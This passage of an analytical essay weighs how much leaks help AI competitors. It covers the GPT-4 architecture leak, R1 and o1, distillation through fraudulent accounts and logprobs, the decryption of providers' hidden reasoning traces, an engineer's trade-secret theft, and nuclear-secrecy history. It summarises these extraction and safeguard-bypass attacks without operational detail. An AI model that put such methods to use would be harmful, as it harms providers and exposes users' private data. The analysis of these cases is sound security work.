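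The leak also included a running cost that nobody could have calculated from the model's size alone. GPT-4 reportedly cost three times as much to run as OpenAI's older 175-billion-parameter Davinci model, although two of GPT-4's experts together have only about 27 percent more parameters than Davinci. The difference was reportedly due to larger clusters of chips and less efficient use of them.

Outsiders could have worked out part of the design without the leak. Patel and Wong estimate that a chat service needs to produce up to about 33 tokens per second to keep up with fast readers. A dense model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, would have to read about 67 terabytes from memory every second to reach that speed. They calculate that even eight of Nvidia's H100 chips could not do this, yet OpenAI was serving GPT-4 at reading speed on older chips. They concluded that the model did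 not use all its weights for every token. But this argument depends on assuming that GPT-4 has more than a trillion weights, because a much smaller dense model could also have been fast enough.

Some rivals had probably heard the details before the public did. Soumith Chintala, a founder of the PyTorch software project who then worked at Meta, responded to Hotz's claim by saying that he "might have heard the same" and that people passed such information around privately. Patel and Wong say they outlined GPT-4's design in January 2023, two months before its release. Publication would have been more useful to people without such contacts, but few of them could afford to train a model of that size.

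Any later model is hard to trace to the leak, because researchers had already published its main idea, the mixture of experts. The Decoder notes that the idea is nearly 30 years old and that Google had used it in a large language model, the Switch Transformer. AI Archive's *Got You* claims that companies needed several months after the leak to train and serve such models at scale, and that Mistral was the first to succeed, with Mixtral in December 2023. Mixtral used two experts per token, as GPT-4 did according to the leak. But Google researchers had published GShard, which also used two, in 2020, so Mistral could have taken the design from there.

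The leak may still have made laboratories more willing to commit to the design. Published papers had shown that a mixture of experts could work, and the leak suggested that the best product on the market used one. Nobody has measured this benefit.

Patel and Wong argued that OpenAI was hiding the architecture because "what they've built is replicable," and expected Google, Meta, Anthropic and others to match GPT-4 soon. Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 on Epoch's index in March 2024, about eight months after the leak. Some competitors were presumably well into developing their own models by July 2023, so the leak can't have saved them the whole development time. Even for companies that used the leak, choosing the number of experts was probably a small part of the work.

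### The announcement of o1

An announcement can help rivals even without technical details, by showing that something is possible, as the first atomic bomb did. In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI said it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, and that the model's scores rose with more of this training and with more time to think. Customers could see a summary of the reasoning but not the full text.

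OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model with similar abilities, four months later. That is a short time to develop such a model, so either the announcement helped DeepSeek a lot, or the company had already done much of the work, or it got help from OpenAI's outputs.

DeepSeek's account mostly supports the second explanation. Its paper on R1 describes an earlier version, R1-Zero, which the company trained by applying reinforcement learning to its V3 base model without first giving it worked examples to imitate. The rewards depended mainly on whether the final answer was correct. During training, the model's score on AIME, an American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. DeepSeek had introduced the learning algorithm in a paper on mathematical reasoning in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1.

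The R1 paper also lists methods that DeepSeek tried without success, such as using a separate model to grade each step of the reasoning and using a search procedure to explore many possible continuations. A company with OpenAI's recipe would have had less reason to try these. The announcement could still have given DeepSeek confidence that reinforcement learning would keep improving results at a larger scale. The February paper shows that DeepSeek had a suitable algorithm, but not that it planned before September to spend heavily on it.

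OpenAI favors the third explanation. It accused DeepSeek of bypassing its safeguards to steal the hidden reasoning, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* In written testimony to a congressional committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood called R1 the result of the first highly publicized distillation attack, and said that DeepSeek's paper described using external data to improve the model. But external data need not come from OpenAI, and Mahmood was arguing the American companies' side.

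DeepSeek has also denied part of the accusation. In the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, the company said it had not deliberately trained its base model on OpenAI's outputs. It acknowledged that the web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek is no more neutral than OpenAI, but other laboratories could try the method it describes, so its account is easier to check than an accusation based on private logs.

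Other companies probably learned more from R1 than from o1. Anyone could download R1, read its full reasoning and follow a description of how DeepSeek had trained it. A laboratory that started a similar project in February 2025 had little left to gain from a leak of o1's basic method.

### Answers collected in bulk

A rival can also distill a model by collecting its answers as a customer. On February 23, 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models:

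| Company | Exchanges | What the company was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding by AI agents, tool use |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It said the companies had gone through resellers, one of which managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The accused companies apparently thought answers from the newest model were the most valuable. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

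Eleven days earlier, OpenAI had sent Congress a complaint that DeepSeek was using outputs from American models to train the next generation of its R1 chatbot (Taipei Times, 2026). The News, a Pakistani newspaper that carried Reuters' report, quoted OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters.

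Outsiders can't easily check these accusations. Anthropic said it had identified each company "with high confidence" from network addresses, account data and other clues, but its post does not include the logs. It also argued that the campaigns strengthen the case for restricting exports of advanced chips to China, a policy it already supported. It is still believable that such campaigns took place, since Google and OpenAI have described similar ones, but all three companies have an interest in making the problem look serious.

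The best available estimate of how much the data helped comes from Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on the open Olmo models. In Interconnects, he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which would mean Moonshot and MiniMax had collected between 150 and 400 billion tokens. One of the fine-tuning datasets for Olmo 3 had 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thought a dataset ten times as large would be reasonable. He concluded that the amount of text Moonshot and MiniMax collected could meaningfully improve a model.

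On the same assumptions, DeepSeek would have collected only about 1.5 to 4 billion tokens. Lambert expected the tokens to make a negligible difference to DeepSeek's next model and suspected that a small team had collected them without the rest of the company knowing. DeepSeek, the company politicians mention most often, may therefore have gained the least from Claude.

The number of tokens is a crude measure, as Lambert points out. A company that lacks training data for some skill can gain a lot from a small, well-chosen sample. The 2025 research model s1 is an open model fine-tuned on only 1,000 questions with reasoning text from Google's Gemini, and this fine-tuning made it much better at competition mathematics. But answers from a stronger model sometimes make the model trained on them worse, and working out which answers help is itself a research problem.

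Lambert also thinks distillation has become less important for the best models, because they need large amounts of reinforcement learning. This training requires a model to learn from its own attempts, so a rival can't use Claude's instead. The rival can still use Claude to write tasks or grade the attempts, as Anthropic says DeepSeek did. Overall, he thinks the campaigns were not crucial to the Chinese laboratories' results, and that their effect would be hard to express as months saved.

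Interconnected, a technology newsletter, similarly argues that losing access to distillation would temporarily set back some Chinese laboratories, mainly the independent ones. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, took the threat more seriously in a memo reported by ASIS International, but he said only that distillation could produce models that appear comparable "on select benchmarks" at a fraction of the cost.

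The money saved is easier to estimate than the time saved. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 150 to 400 billion tokens would cost between $1.5 million and $4 million. Lambert sees buying tokens as a way for companies that have money but can't buy enough chips to rent computing power. They don't have to build a cluster or smuggle hardware, and they pay only for what they use.

### Why text is enough, and what logprobs add

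Distillation works with ordinary text because each token is a sample from the model's probabilities. Suppose the provider's model gives token $i$ the probability $P_i$ and the student gives it $Q_i$. If the student can see all the provider's probabilities, the usual training method changes its score for each token in proportion to

$$P_i - Q_i$$

In the toy model of width two, one prompt gave the three tokens probabilities of 26, 70.5 and 3.5 percent. A student that starts with a third for each and trains on this full list would change its scores in proportion to the differences, which are −7, +37 and −30 points. If it has only the text, and the provider's model wrote the second token, it treats that token's probability as 100 percent and the others as zero, so the changes are −33, +67 and −33. If the model wrote the first token, they are +67, −33 and −33. Each is a rough estimate, but over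 many samples they average to −7, +37 and −30. Training on text therefore changes the student in the same way on average as training on the full list, but with more noise.

The noise matters most for unlikely tokens. The third token appears only about once in 29 samples, so estimating its probability to within about 10% would take roughly 2,800 samples. A single logprob gives that probability exactly. Sampling errors average out over a large collection of text, so a rival with few prompts would benefit much more from logprobs than one with millions.

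Text also has practical advantages over probabilities. Any model can read text, but the two models' lists of probabilities don't match if the rival's model splits words into different tokens from the provider's, as it may. And a rival that wants Claude to grade an answer or write a programming task needs the grade or the task, and has little use for the probability of each word.

Full lists would also have been too expensive at this scale. Even with a recovered layer, they would cost about $5,600 per million outputs, or about $840 million for 150 billion token positions. The five logprobs that OpenAI returned with each token would have been far cheaper and often contain most of the probability, but a customer can get those without a stolen layer.

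This weakens the claim that stealing the final layer gives a rival an important shortcut to distillation. The layer makes full outputs cheaper to get, but the largest campaigns that Anthropic described did not need them, and the Chinese companies apparently got what they wanted from the text. Carlini and colleagues' attack also did not work on Anthropic's models.

### The reasoning that providers hide

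Providers try to hide a model's reasoning because it would teach a rival more than any other text the model produces. Unlike a final answer, it shows how the model broke the problem into steps. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) found that an ordinary customer could defeat the encryption Anthropic, OpenAI and Google used to protect this text.

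The researchers tested the weakness on models from all three companies, including Anthropic's Opus 4.8. They could not prove that they had recovered the text word for word, because they had no original to compare it with. But on 120 programming problems, the length of the recovered text closely matched the number of reasoning tokens the providers reported, which suggests that little was missing.

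They also examined 6,708 sessions that other people had posted online and recovered 315,320 blocks of reasoning. These contained 367 items of personal information and 182 credentials, such as passwords and keys for online services. Some of those people had removed private details from the visible text, but they couldn't read the encrypted part. Exposing this information harmed customers rather than providers, and a competitor would have little use for the credentials.

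A rival would be more interested in the reasoning as training material. Panfilov and colleagues estimated that decoding 10,000 long traces would have cost about $720, on top of the cost of generating them. A rival could have avoided the cost of generating them by using sessions that other people had posted. The provider would then have had no suspicious requests to detect on its best model.

The researchers did not train a model on what they recovered, so they did not measure how much it would help, but they cite an experiment that gives some idea. Zhang and colleagues collected GPT-5.4 mini's answers to 10,000 prompts and used another model to guess the reasoning behind them. They then fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It scored 68.4 percent on a mathematics test when trained only on the answers and 76 percent when trained on the guessed reasoning as well, so adding the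 guessed reasoning removed about a quarter of its errors. A leading laboratory would probably gain less, because it already has models that reason well.

The same experiment is also evidence against the leak's importance, because it used synthetic reasoning. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) develops this approach and reports that the synthetic text overlaps heavily with the real reasoning where that is available. Models trained on the synthetic text did better in mathematics, science and coding than models trained on answers and summaries from other models. Genuine traces are probably better still, but the leak's value depends on how much better, which these experiments don't measure.

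Genuine traces may also sometimes be poor teaching material. Panfilov and colleagues found that some of GPT-5's reasoning consisted of nearly unreadable fragments. On one contest problem, Opus 4.8 stated the correct answer, apparently from memory, before trying to solve it. A student model trained on such text might copy the style without learning a method. A rival could still learn something from the traces about how the provider trained its model.

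A further test suggested that some of Claude's reasoning had already reached a rival. When the researchers started Kimi K3's reasoning with a short excerpt from Opus 4.8's, the rest of its reasoning and its answer became much more like Claude's, and in some cases the answer was almost identical. Anthropic had accused Moonshot, Kimi K3's developer, and other companies of trying to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. But the researchers call this analysis exploratory, and a model can also pick up Claude's style from text people have posted online.

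The cryptographer Matthew Green reported an earlier form of the weakness in May 2026, but he says the providers did not accept that it had any security implications. All of them acknowledged the later report from Panfilov and colleagues, and by August their fixes had stopped the attacks. The researchers recommended keeping the reasoning on the provider's own computers, or tying each encrypted block to the customer and conversation it came from.

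Neither measure would hide the reasoning completely. A model has to read its earlier reasoning to continue a conversation, so someone may still be able to get it to reveal the text. A fix also can't recover any traces that a rival decoded before the providers acted. Those traces could remain useful for distillation for months, since a student model can learn from good worked examples even after the model that wrote them is no longer the best.

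### Knowledge that leaves with employees

Employees who leave can take documents and unwritten skills with them. The best-known criminal case in AI concerns Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The material covered Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer.

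While still at Google, Ding founded a company in China called Zhisuan and told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it" from a company document. Like a stolen training method, a better cluster could have helped with every model the company trained.

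Ding's sales pitch placed at least as much weight on his skills. The Wire China describes a slide claiming that fewer than ten people in the world, including Ding, could build computing platforms of this size. He had good reason to exaggerate, and the same article calls him a mid-level engineer. But in making the claim, he assumed that investors needed more than a set of documents and would pay for someone who could use them.

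In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that on August 20 the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood. On September 1, the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, and NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* adds that he must pay more than $189,000. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

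The case is weak evidence that the documents helped a rival. The defense argued that many Google employees and contractors could see the files and that nobody had shown any commercial use of them, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The jury still found that Ding had stolen trade secrets, but prosecutors did not have to prove that a competitor had profited. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge considered the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble."

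The documents may still have been valuable. Ding downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023, and prosecutors indicted him in March 2024, so Zhisuan had little time to build anything. An established chip company with hundreds of engineers might have made much better use of them.

Mistral is a more encouraging example for a rival, and it involved no alleged theft. AI Archive says most of its early staff came from Meta, where they had worked on LLaMA. The company started in the spring of 2023, released its first model in September and followed it with Mixtral in December. Its founders also had money and access to chips, and Meta had published a good deal about LLaMA, so their experience can't explain all of this speed. But they already knew how to train a large model, and a new team would have needed much longer to learn this from a leaked description.

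## What nuclear secrecy shows about partial disclosure

AI companies release few of the records that would show how much a leak helped a competitor. Historians know much more about the early nuclear weapons programs, because governments have released many of their papers and some of the designers have described what they learned from others and what they had to work out themselves. These accounts provide a test of both arguments about partial disclosure in cases with known outcomes.

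### The Smyth Report

On August 12, 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government released an official history of the Manhattan Project, its wartime program to build an atomic bomb. *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*, by the historian Wellerstein (2012), calls it one of the great documents of the nuclear age. Its author, the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth, had to describe how the bomb was developed without revealing how to make one.

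Civilian scientists supported publication because they wanted Americans to have the facts they needed as citizens, while the military wanted a document that would set limits on what anyone could say in public. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, and his representatives Smyth and Richard Tolman devised the first rules for declassifying information about nuclear weapons. Groves was willing to reveal general facts, such as which methods of producing bomb material had worked, because he thought people could easily learn them from newspapers. He was more concerned about the details.

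Some critics thought he had chosen badly, since a country that knew which methods worked could start on the right one and discover the details along the way. In a chapter of *Knowing Machines* written with Graham Spinardi, MacKenzie (1996) gives this view some support. He points out that the Manhattan Project had succeeded with both uranium and plutonium bombs, using a different design for each. Later programs could save a great deal by pursuing only one. Suppose each route costs $1 billion and either might fail. A government in a hurry would pay for both, but once it learns that one of them has worked, it can pay for that one alone and save $1 billion, even without instructions. MacKenzie says this kind of confidence considerably helped the early Soviet project, which concentrated on plutonium.

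The bombings had already revealed the more important fact that an atomic bomb could work. According to MacKenzie, the German and Soviet governments were not convinced before 1945 that a bomb was feasible enough to justify spending on the American scale. He thinks the first test and the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, together with the perceived threat from the West, explain why the Soviet Union suddenly turned a modest research effort into a top priority. Britain's first test, in 1952, had a similar but milder effect on France, where many people had assumed that only a superpower could build a bomb.

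This is good evidence that a single fact can change a rival's decision, even though knowing that bombs work is of no direct use in building one. OpenAI's announcement of o1 may have encouraged other laboratories in a similar way. The width of gpt-3.5-turbo could not have done so, because anyone could already see that the model worked. The Smyth Report is more like the reported design of GPT-4, from which competitors learned which broad approach a successful product had used.

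The report's editors also tried to take back a detail they had released. A sentence in the Army's first edition, of about 1,000 copies, said that by-products of the nuclear reaction had nearly prevented the plutonium reactors at Hanford from operating, an effect known as poisoning. The Princeton University Press edition, published in September, omitted the sentence. In 1948, the American physicist Arnold Kramish examined the Russian translation and found the sentence there word for word, although the translators gave the Princeton edition as their main source. He concluded that at least one Soviet specialist had read the report closely and that the information was no longer secret.

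This story is weaker evidence than people often assume that trying to hide something draws attention to it. The British edition of 1945 apparently kept the sentence, so the translators could have found it without noticing any deletion. But the story does show that a provider can't rely on a rival overlooking a published detail. OpenAI's request to keep the width of gpt-3.5-turbo private was safer in this respect because, although readers learned of the request, no earlier edition had given the number.

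### What the Soviet Union got from its spies

Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist, worked at Los Alamos with the British mission. In June 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a description of the plutonium bomb, including a detailed diagram, several weeks before its first test. The Princeton physicist von Hippel names Ted Hall as a second source for the same design. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a set of reading notes on a history of the hydrogen bomb, quotes a Soviet physicist who found about 10,000 pages of secret reports, most of them American, in the security service's safes after the war.

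Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, received Fuchs's documents in the second half of 1945. His team was already working on its own design but decided copying the American one would be safer. Von Hippel says the designers feared execution if their first test failed. A design that had already worked was therefore valuable to them even if it saved no time.

The copy still took four years, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project. Khariton later said that Fuchs's information "did not lessen substantially the volume of experimental work" and that his team had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. He had a motive to play down the spies' contribution, because that left more credit for Soviet scientists, but the size of his staff supports his account. He first asked for 70 people, which his superiors thought was a lot, and eventually needed many times that number. MacKenzie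 adds that Fuchs's data and the Smyth Report gave the team enough confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once than the Americans had.

It is harder to say how much time the documents saved, because nobody knows how long the Soviet Union would have taken without them. One rough check is to compare the first five nuclear programs. The dates below are MacKenzie's, and he drew partly on David Holloway's histories of the Soviet project:

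| Program | Start | First test | Years | Help with the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No earlier program to learn from |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Fuchs's diagram and description |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Former Los Alamos staff, including Fuchs |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No known attempt to copy |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Less design information than Fuchs supplied |

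France took about as long as Britain, without a design to copy. If the documents had saved many years, the Soviet Union and Britain should have taken much less time than France. But France started later, when more information was public, and the five countries differed in resources and urgency. MacKenzie warns against using such figures to calculate how long a bomb takes. At most, they suggest that a detailed design did not cut a project from several years to several months.

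A likely reason is that the bomb material took longer to obtain than the design. MacKenzie reports that building the Hanford reactors took up to 45,000 workers at a time, while Los Alamos had a technical staff of around 3,000. Dennis writes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, that the Soviet Union had to create an entire nuclear industry and that this took four years, which was the whole time between receiving the documents and testing the bomb.

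If producing the material takes four years and designing the bomb takes three, and both start together, the bomb is ready after four years. Documents that cut the design work to one year save money and make a failure less likely, but they do not bring that date forward. Only a leak that speeds up production of the material can do that. Some of the reports the Soviet Union stole concerned nuclear reactions and reactors, so they may have sped up production and saved time, even though the design was not what held the Soviet Union back.

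Computing power plays a similar role for some AI developers. A laboratory that has to wait a year for new chips can spend the year testing designs on the ones it has, so learning a competitor's design may not get its next model out any sooner. A laboratory whose cluster is ready has more to gain, because every month it spends choosing a design delays training the final model by a month.

But AI design work uses up scarce computing power, because laboratories test ideas on the same kind of chips they use for training, whereas Los Alamos could run many of its experiments without plutonium. A leaked result that makes 20 percent of an AI laboratory's tests unnecessary frees chips for other work, so a stolen method has some value even when computing power is the bottleneck. A single leaked width would make very few tests unnecessary.

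The Soviet bomb program supports the premise that a component is of little direct use without the rest of the system. Fuchs gave the Soviets something close to a complete design, and they still had to build an industry before they could use it. That makes the case stronger evidence for the premise than the theft of a model's final layer. The case also supports the argument that a leak helps a rival by narrowing its search, since the Soviet team could drop approaches it would otherwise have had to try.

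### A bomb designed from published sources

In 1964, Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, set out to learn how far a country could get in designing a nuclear bomb without any leaked information. It asked two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a bomb that would give a small nation "a significant effect on their foreign relations" (National Security Archive, 2025). Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. Livermore called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country that might acquire nuclear weapons.

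The participants could read only unclassified literature, though they could use the laboratory's computers for their calculations. They communicated with the supervising committee in writing, so that the members' facial expressions would not reveal whether a guess was right. An expert's reaction to a guess can also disclose part of an AI company's secrets, as when OpenAI confirmed the widths that Carlini and colleagues had measured.

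The physicists chose a plutonium bomb, although they thought a uranium bomb of the type used at Hiroshima would have taken much less time to design. They found plutonium more interesting and more promising for later development. Two reviewers said that a real government might have cared more about quick results. The project was supposed to last a year but took three, with about three person-years of work.

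In April 1967 the design underwent a "hypothetical test," meaning nobody built or exploded anything. Over the following months, Dobson and Selden briefed the CIA, the State Department and other agencies without knowing whether the bomb would have exploded. They found out only after their final briefing at Livermore, when James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, told Dobson that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang," comparable to Hiroshima.

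The result is less alarming than it may sound. Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have designed the bomb. These three young physicists were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, and Livermore had selected them for their ability to do independent research. They also acknowledged in their report that, unlike the scientists of the Manhattan Project, they knew a bomb could be built and had twenty years of publications on related subjects to draw on.

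A design on paper also leaves out most of the work. The participants assumed that their imaginary country had factories, laboratories and a supply of plutonium, and their report describes the plutonium as the main expense. It estimates that the plants would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with several hundred employees. The design took only three person-years, so a leaked blueprint would have saved the country very little of the total cost.

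The reviewers also could not be certain that the design would have worked. Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, both failed, although the laboratory had all of Los Alamos's written knowledge. After one of them, the tower that held the bomb was still standing. Dennis says the designers had never built a nuclear weapon and were trying unfamiliar materials and methods. The physicists of the Nth Country Experiment called their design credible without a test. They may well have been right, but they never had to find out what would go wrong in manufacturing it.

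The experiment is evidence against the premise that a rival could not easily have learned a secret another way. It also supports the limited-use argument's premise that a competitor can produce the leaked component itself with little extra effort. A laboratory that can train a large language model can train its own final layer, just as a country able to produce plutonium could probably find a few good physicists. But the experiment is weaker evidence about facts that nobody can derive from theory. A competitor could not have worked out from general knowledge of transformers whether OpenAI had chosen a width of 4,096 or 5,120, so it would have needed to measure the width or infer it from the model's behavior.

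### The *Progressive* case

In February 1979, the American magazine *The Progressive* asked the Department of Energy to check the technical facts in an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer. The article explained how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had written it from public sources and interviews, without access to secret documents. The department replied that parts of it were secret and offered to help rewrite them. When the magazine refused, the government sued.

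The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which defines "restricted data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, along with some information about nuclear materials, unless officials have declassified it. *AI “Born Secret”?*, by Zhang and Henderson, explains that most information is public until the government classifies it, but restricted data is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person works alone from public sources. Lawyers call this the born-secret doctrine.

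The government conceded that some of the facts in Morland's magazine article were public, but argued that explaining certain concepts together for the first time was dangerous. This is an example of the mosaic theory. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had published on the hydrogen bomb, supported the government and stated that the public literature did not reveal the design described in the manuscript.

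In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Warren agreed and issued a preliminary injunction against publishing the technical passages. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb faster by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys," though it was not a do-it-yourself guide, since building the bomb also took a large industry and a team of skilled scientists. As an example of a blind alley, he described how French physicists in the late 1930s left an important effect out of their equations for a nuclear chain reaction, and no nuclear physicist noticed the mistake for about a year.

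Warren's reasoning is one of the clearest statements of the narrowing argument. He accepted the other side's main points, that the article was incomplete and of no use without factories and experts, but still concluded that it could save a country time. He also recognized that finding facts in public sources takes skill, so a country that could have collected the same material might not have known which parts mattered. This is a good reason to doubt that a leak is harmless merely because its contents are scattered through the public literature.

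His evidence for the size of the effect was weaker. The experts' affidavits conflicted, and he admitted that intelligent and patriotic people held opposite opinions. He decided by weighing the risk of seriously infringing the freedom of the press if he wrongly stopped the article against the risk of nuclear annihilation if he wrongly allowed it. This argument justifies caution even if the article would probably have changed nothing, so the injunction is not strong evidence that the article would have helped anyone.

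The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* describes the ruling as one of the few in American history that stopped the publication of a story. Others published the relevant technical details while the case was still in progress, so the ruling did not last and the case never reached the Supreme Court. MacKenzie writes that the lawsuit had drawn attention to Morland's article and confirmed some of his guesses. It also made collecting information about the hydrogen bomb a political cause. Officials had declassified a detailed report by mistake, and a student working for the American Civil Liberties Union found it on the public shelves of the library at Los Alamos.

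Warren's prediction has not had a fair test. He wrote in 1979 that five countries had the hydrogen bomb, and in the mid-1990s MacKenzie and Spinardi still counted only five known to have one. If the published article had been enough to get a country past its remaining obstacles, a sixth might have built one by then. But few countries had an atomic bomb to build on, and some may not have wanted a hydrogen bomb or may have kept one secret. The count is better evidence against the claim that publication would quickly spread the weapon than against the claim that it could save an existing program some time.

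The collapse of the case supports the objection that a rival may be able to find a secret elsewhere. It also shows how the reaction to a leak can reveal more than the leak itself did. Morland's account was only a set of inferences until the government went to court over it. An AI company has the same problem when an outsider publishes an estimate of a model's size. If the company denies only the wrong estimates, its silence will confirm the right one. OpenAI did not comment on the reported design of GPT-4, and a policy of never commenting on such reports would reveal the least to a competitor.

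### Why documents were not enough

Scientists at first expected building an atomic bomb to be easy once they had the material. For this reason, Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, according to The Independent. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct the laboratory, thought three experienced scientists and about as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. An early plan for the laboratory called for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later, it had around 3,000 technical staff. Much of the difficulty turned out to be engineering, such as shaping metals and making parts precisely enough.

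MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that much of what the staff learned was tacit. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definition of explicit knowledge, the opposite of tacit knowledge, as "information or instructions that can be formulated in words or symbols." A blueprint is explicit, but an engineer's sense that a casting looks wrong may not be. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if everyone stopped designing nuclear weapons and the last designers died without training successors, the weapons would in a sense have been uninvented, and a later generation would partly have to invent them again.

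The British program had both documents and people. More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and some of them wrote a manual from memory that was meant to spare Britain from repeating the laborious American work. Britain still needed five years to build a bomb. In 1944, planners had expected the postwar atomic research establishment to need fewer than 400 staff, but by early 1952 the program employed over 5,000 people outside its industrial workforce, more than 1,000 of them on weapons. The Los Alamos veterans knew what the finished bomb should be like, but each had seen only part of the work and often didn't know how to make a particular component.

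Pakistan seems to have had a bomb design but not the people who knew how to build it. American officials have said that China gave it the complete plans of a bomb that had worked, but the Pakistanis still took several years to master the design. Dennis thinks the plans did little to speed up their work. MacKenzie quotes an American official as saying that having a recipe "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try." These accounts come from officials and news reports about a secret program, so they are less reliable than the British records.

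The argument has limits. The Soviet Union, France and China all built bombs without extensive help from anyone who had built one before. MacKenzie acknowledges that the first test of every successful foreign program appears to have worked, which is hard to explain if success depends on skills that only a previous team can pass on. He also notes that the American designers he interviewed had a stake in the theory. Many of them opposed a ban on nuclear tests, and the claim that designers lose their judgment without tests helped their case. Dennis takes a more moderate view, that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a program slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on, but does not stop it.

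Tacit knowledge also becomes less of a barrier over time, as people build skills into equipment. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA that once worked only for technicians with "golden hands." Laboratories now buy a machine for it. But for a long time, equipment may replace only some of the skill needed. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq bought much of the specialized equipment it needed for nuclear weapons. According to MacKenzie, it still lacked skilled people and had not completed a practical design by 1991.

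AI developers are further along this path in some respects. They can download software for training a model and learn from published descriptions of how others did it, as companies did from DeepSeek's R1. Difficult decisions, such as which data to use or whether to stop a failing run, probably still depend on experience. This supports the limited-use argument for fragments, because learning a model's final layer or width doesn't give a rival that experience. Linwei Ding's pitch to investors was consistent with this, since he offered them his own skill along with Google's technology.

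The argument does not apply in the same way to a complete copy of the weights. The weights already reflect the skill that went into training them, so a thief benefits from that skill without having to learn it.

### Where the nuclear analogy breaks down

Zhang and Henderson apply nuclear law to AI, asking whether a language model that had learned how to build a nuclear weapon could itself be restricted data. They think a court might treat openly released weights as born secret if people could extract the information from them. With a closed model, the company may be able to filter the answers, so perhaps only the answers would count as secret.

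They are concerned with nuclear secrets inside a model, and the Atomic Energy Act would not make the model's own width or architecture secret. They also doubt that controlling information is the right approach. They note that John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a bomb on paper from public sources in 1976. If AI lets ordinary people do the same, they suggest, governments should perhaps concentrate on preventing harm at later stages. For bombs, that could mean controlling nuclear material.

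The comparison between nuclear secrets and AI trade secrets fails most clearly when a rival steals everything. Someone with a bomb's complete blueprint still has to build the bomb, and MacKenzie says it can take a designer's judgment to decide whether two bombs made to the same design are similar enough to treat as identical. A computer can check in minutes whether two copies of a weights file match exactly. The nuclear record is therefore a poor guide to how much a full theft helps a rival, and the Soviet Union's four years of work don't imply that a thief would need years to use a stolen model. The comparison is better for a fragment, since a rival that has only the final layer also has to build the rest.

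AI secrets also lose their value much faster. Fuchs's diagram was four years old when the Soviet Union tested its copy, and a bomb with that design was still a formidable weapon. A four-year-old language model is of little interest to a leading laboratory, and even a new one has typically led Epoch's index for about seven weeks. This weakens the narrowing argument, which requires the rival to act before the leaked fact goes out of date. It can also make delay more valuable. Keeping a bomb design secret for an extra six months gains a government little if the design stays useful for decades, but the same delay may protect an AI company's training method for most of its useful life.

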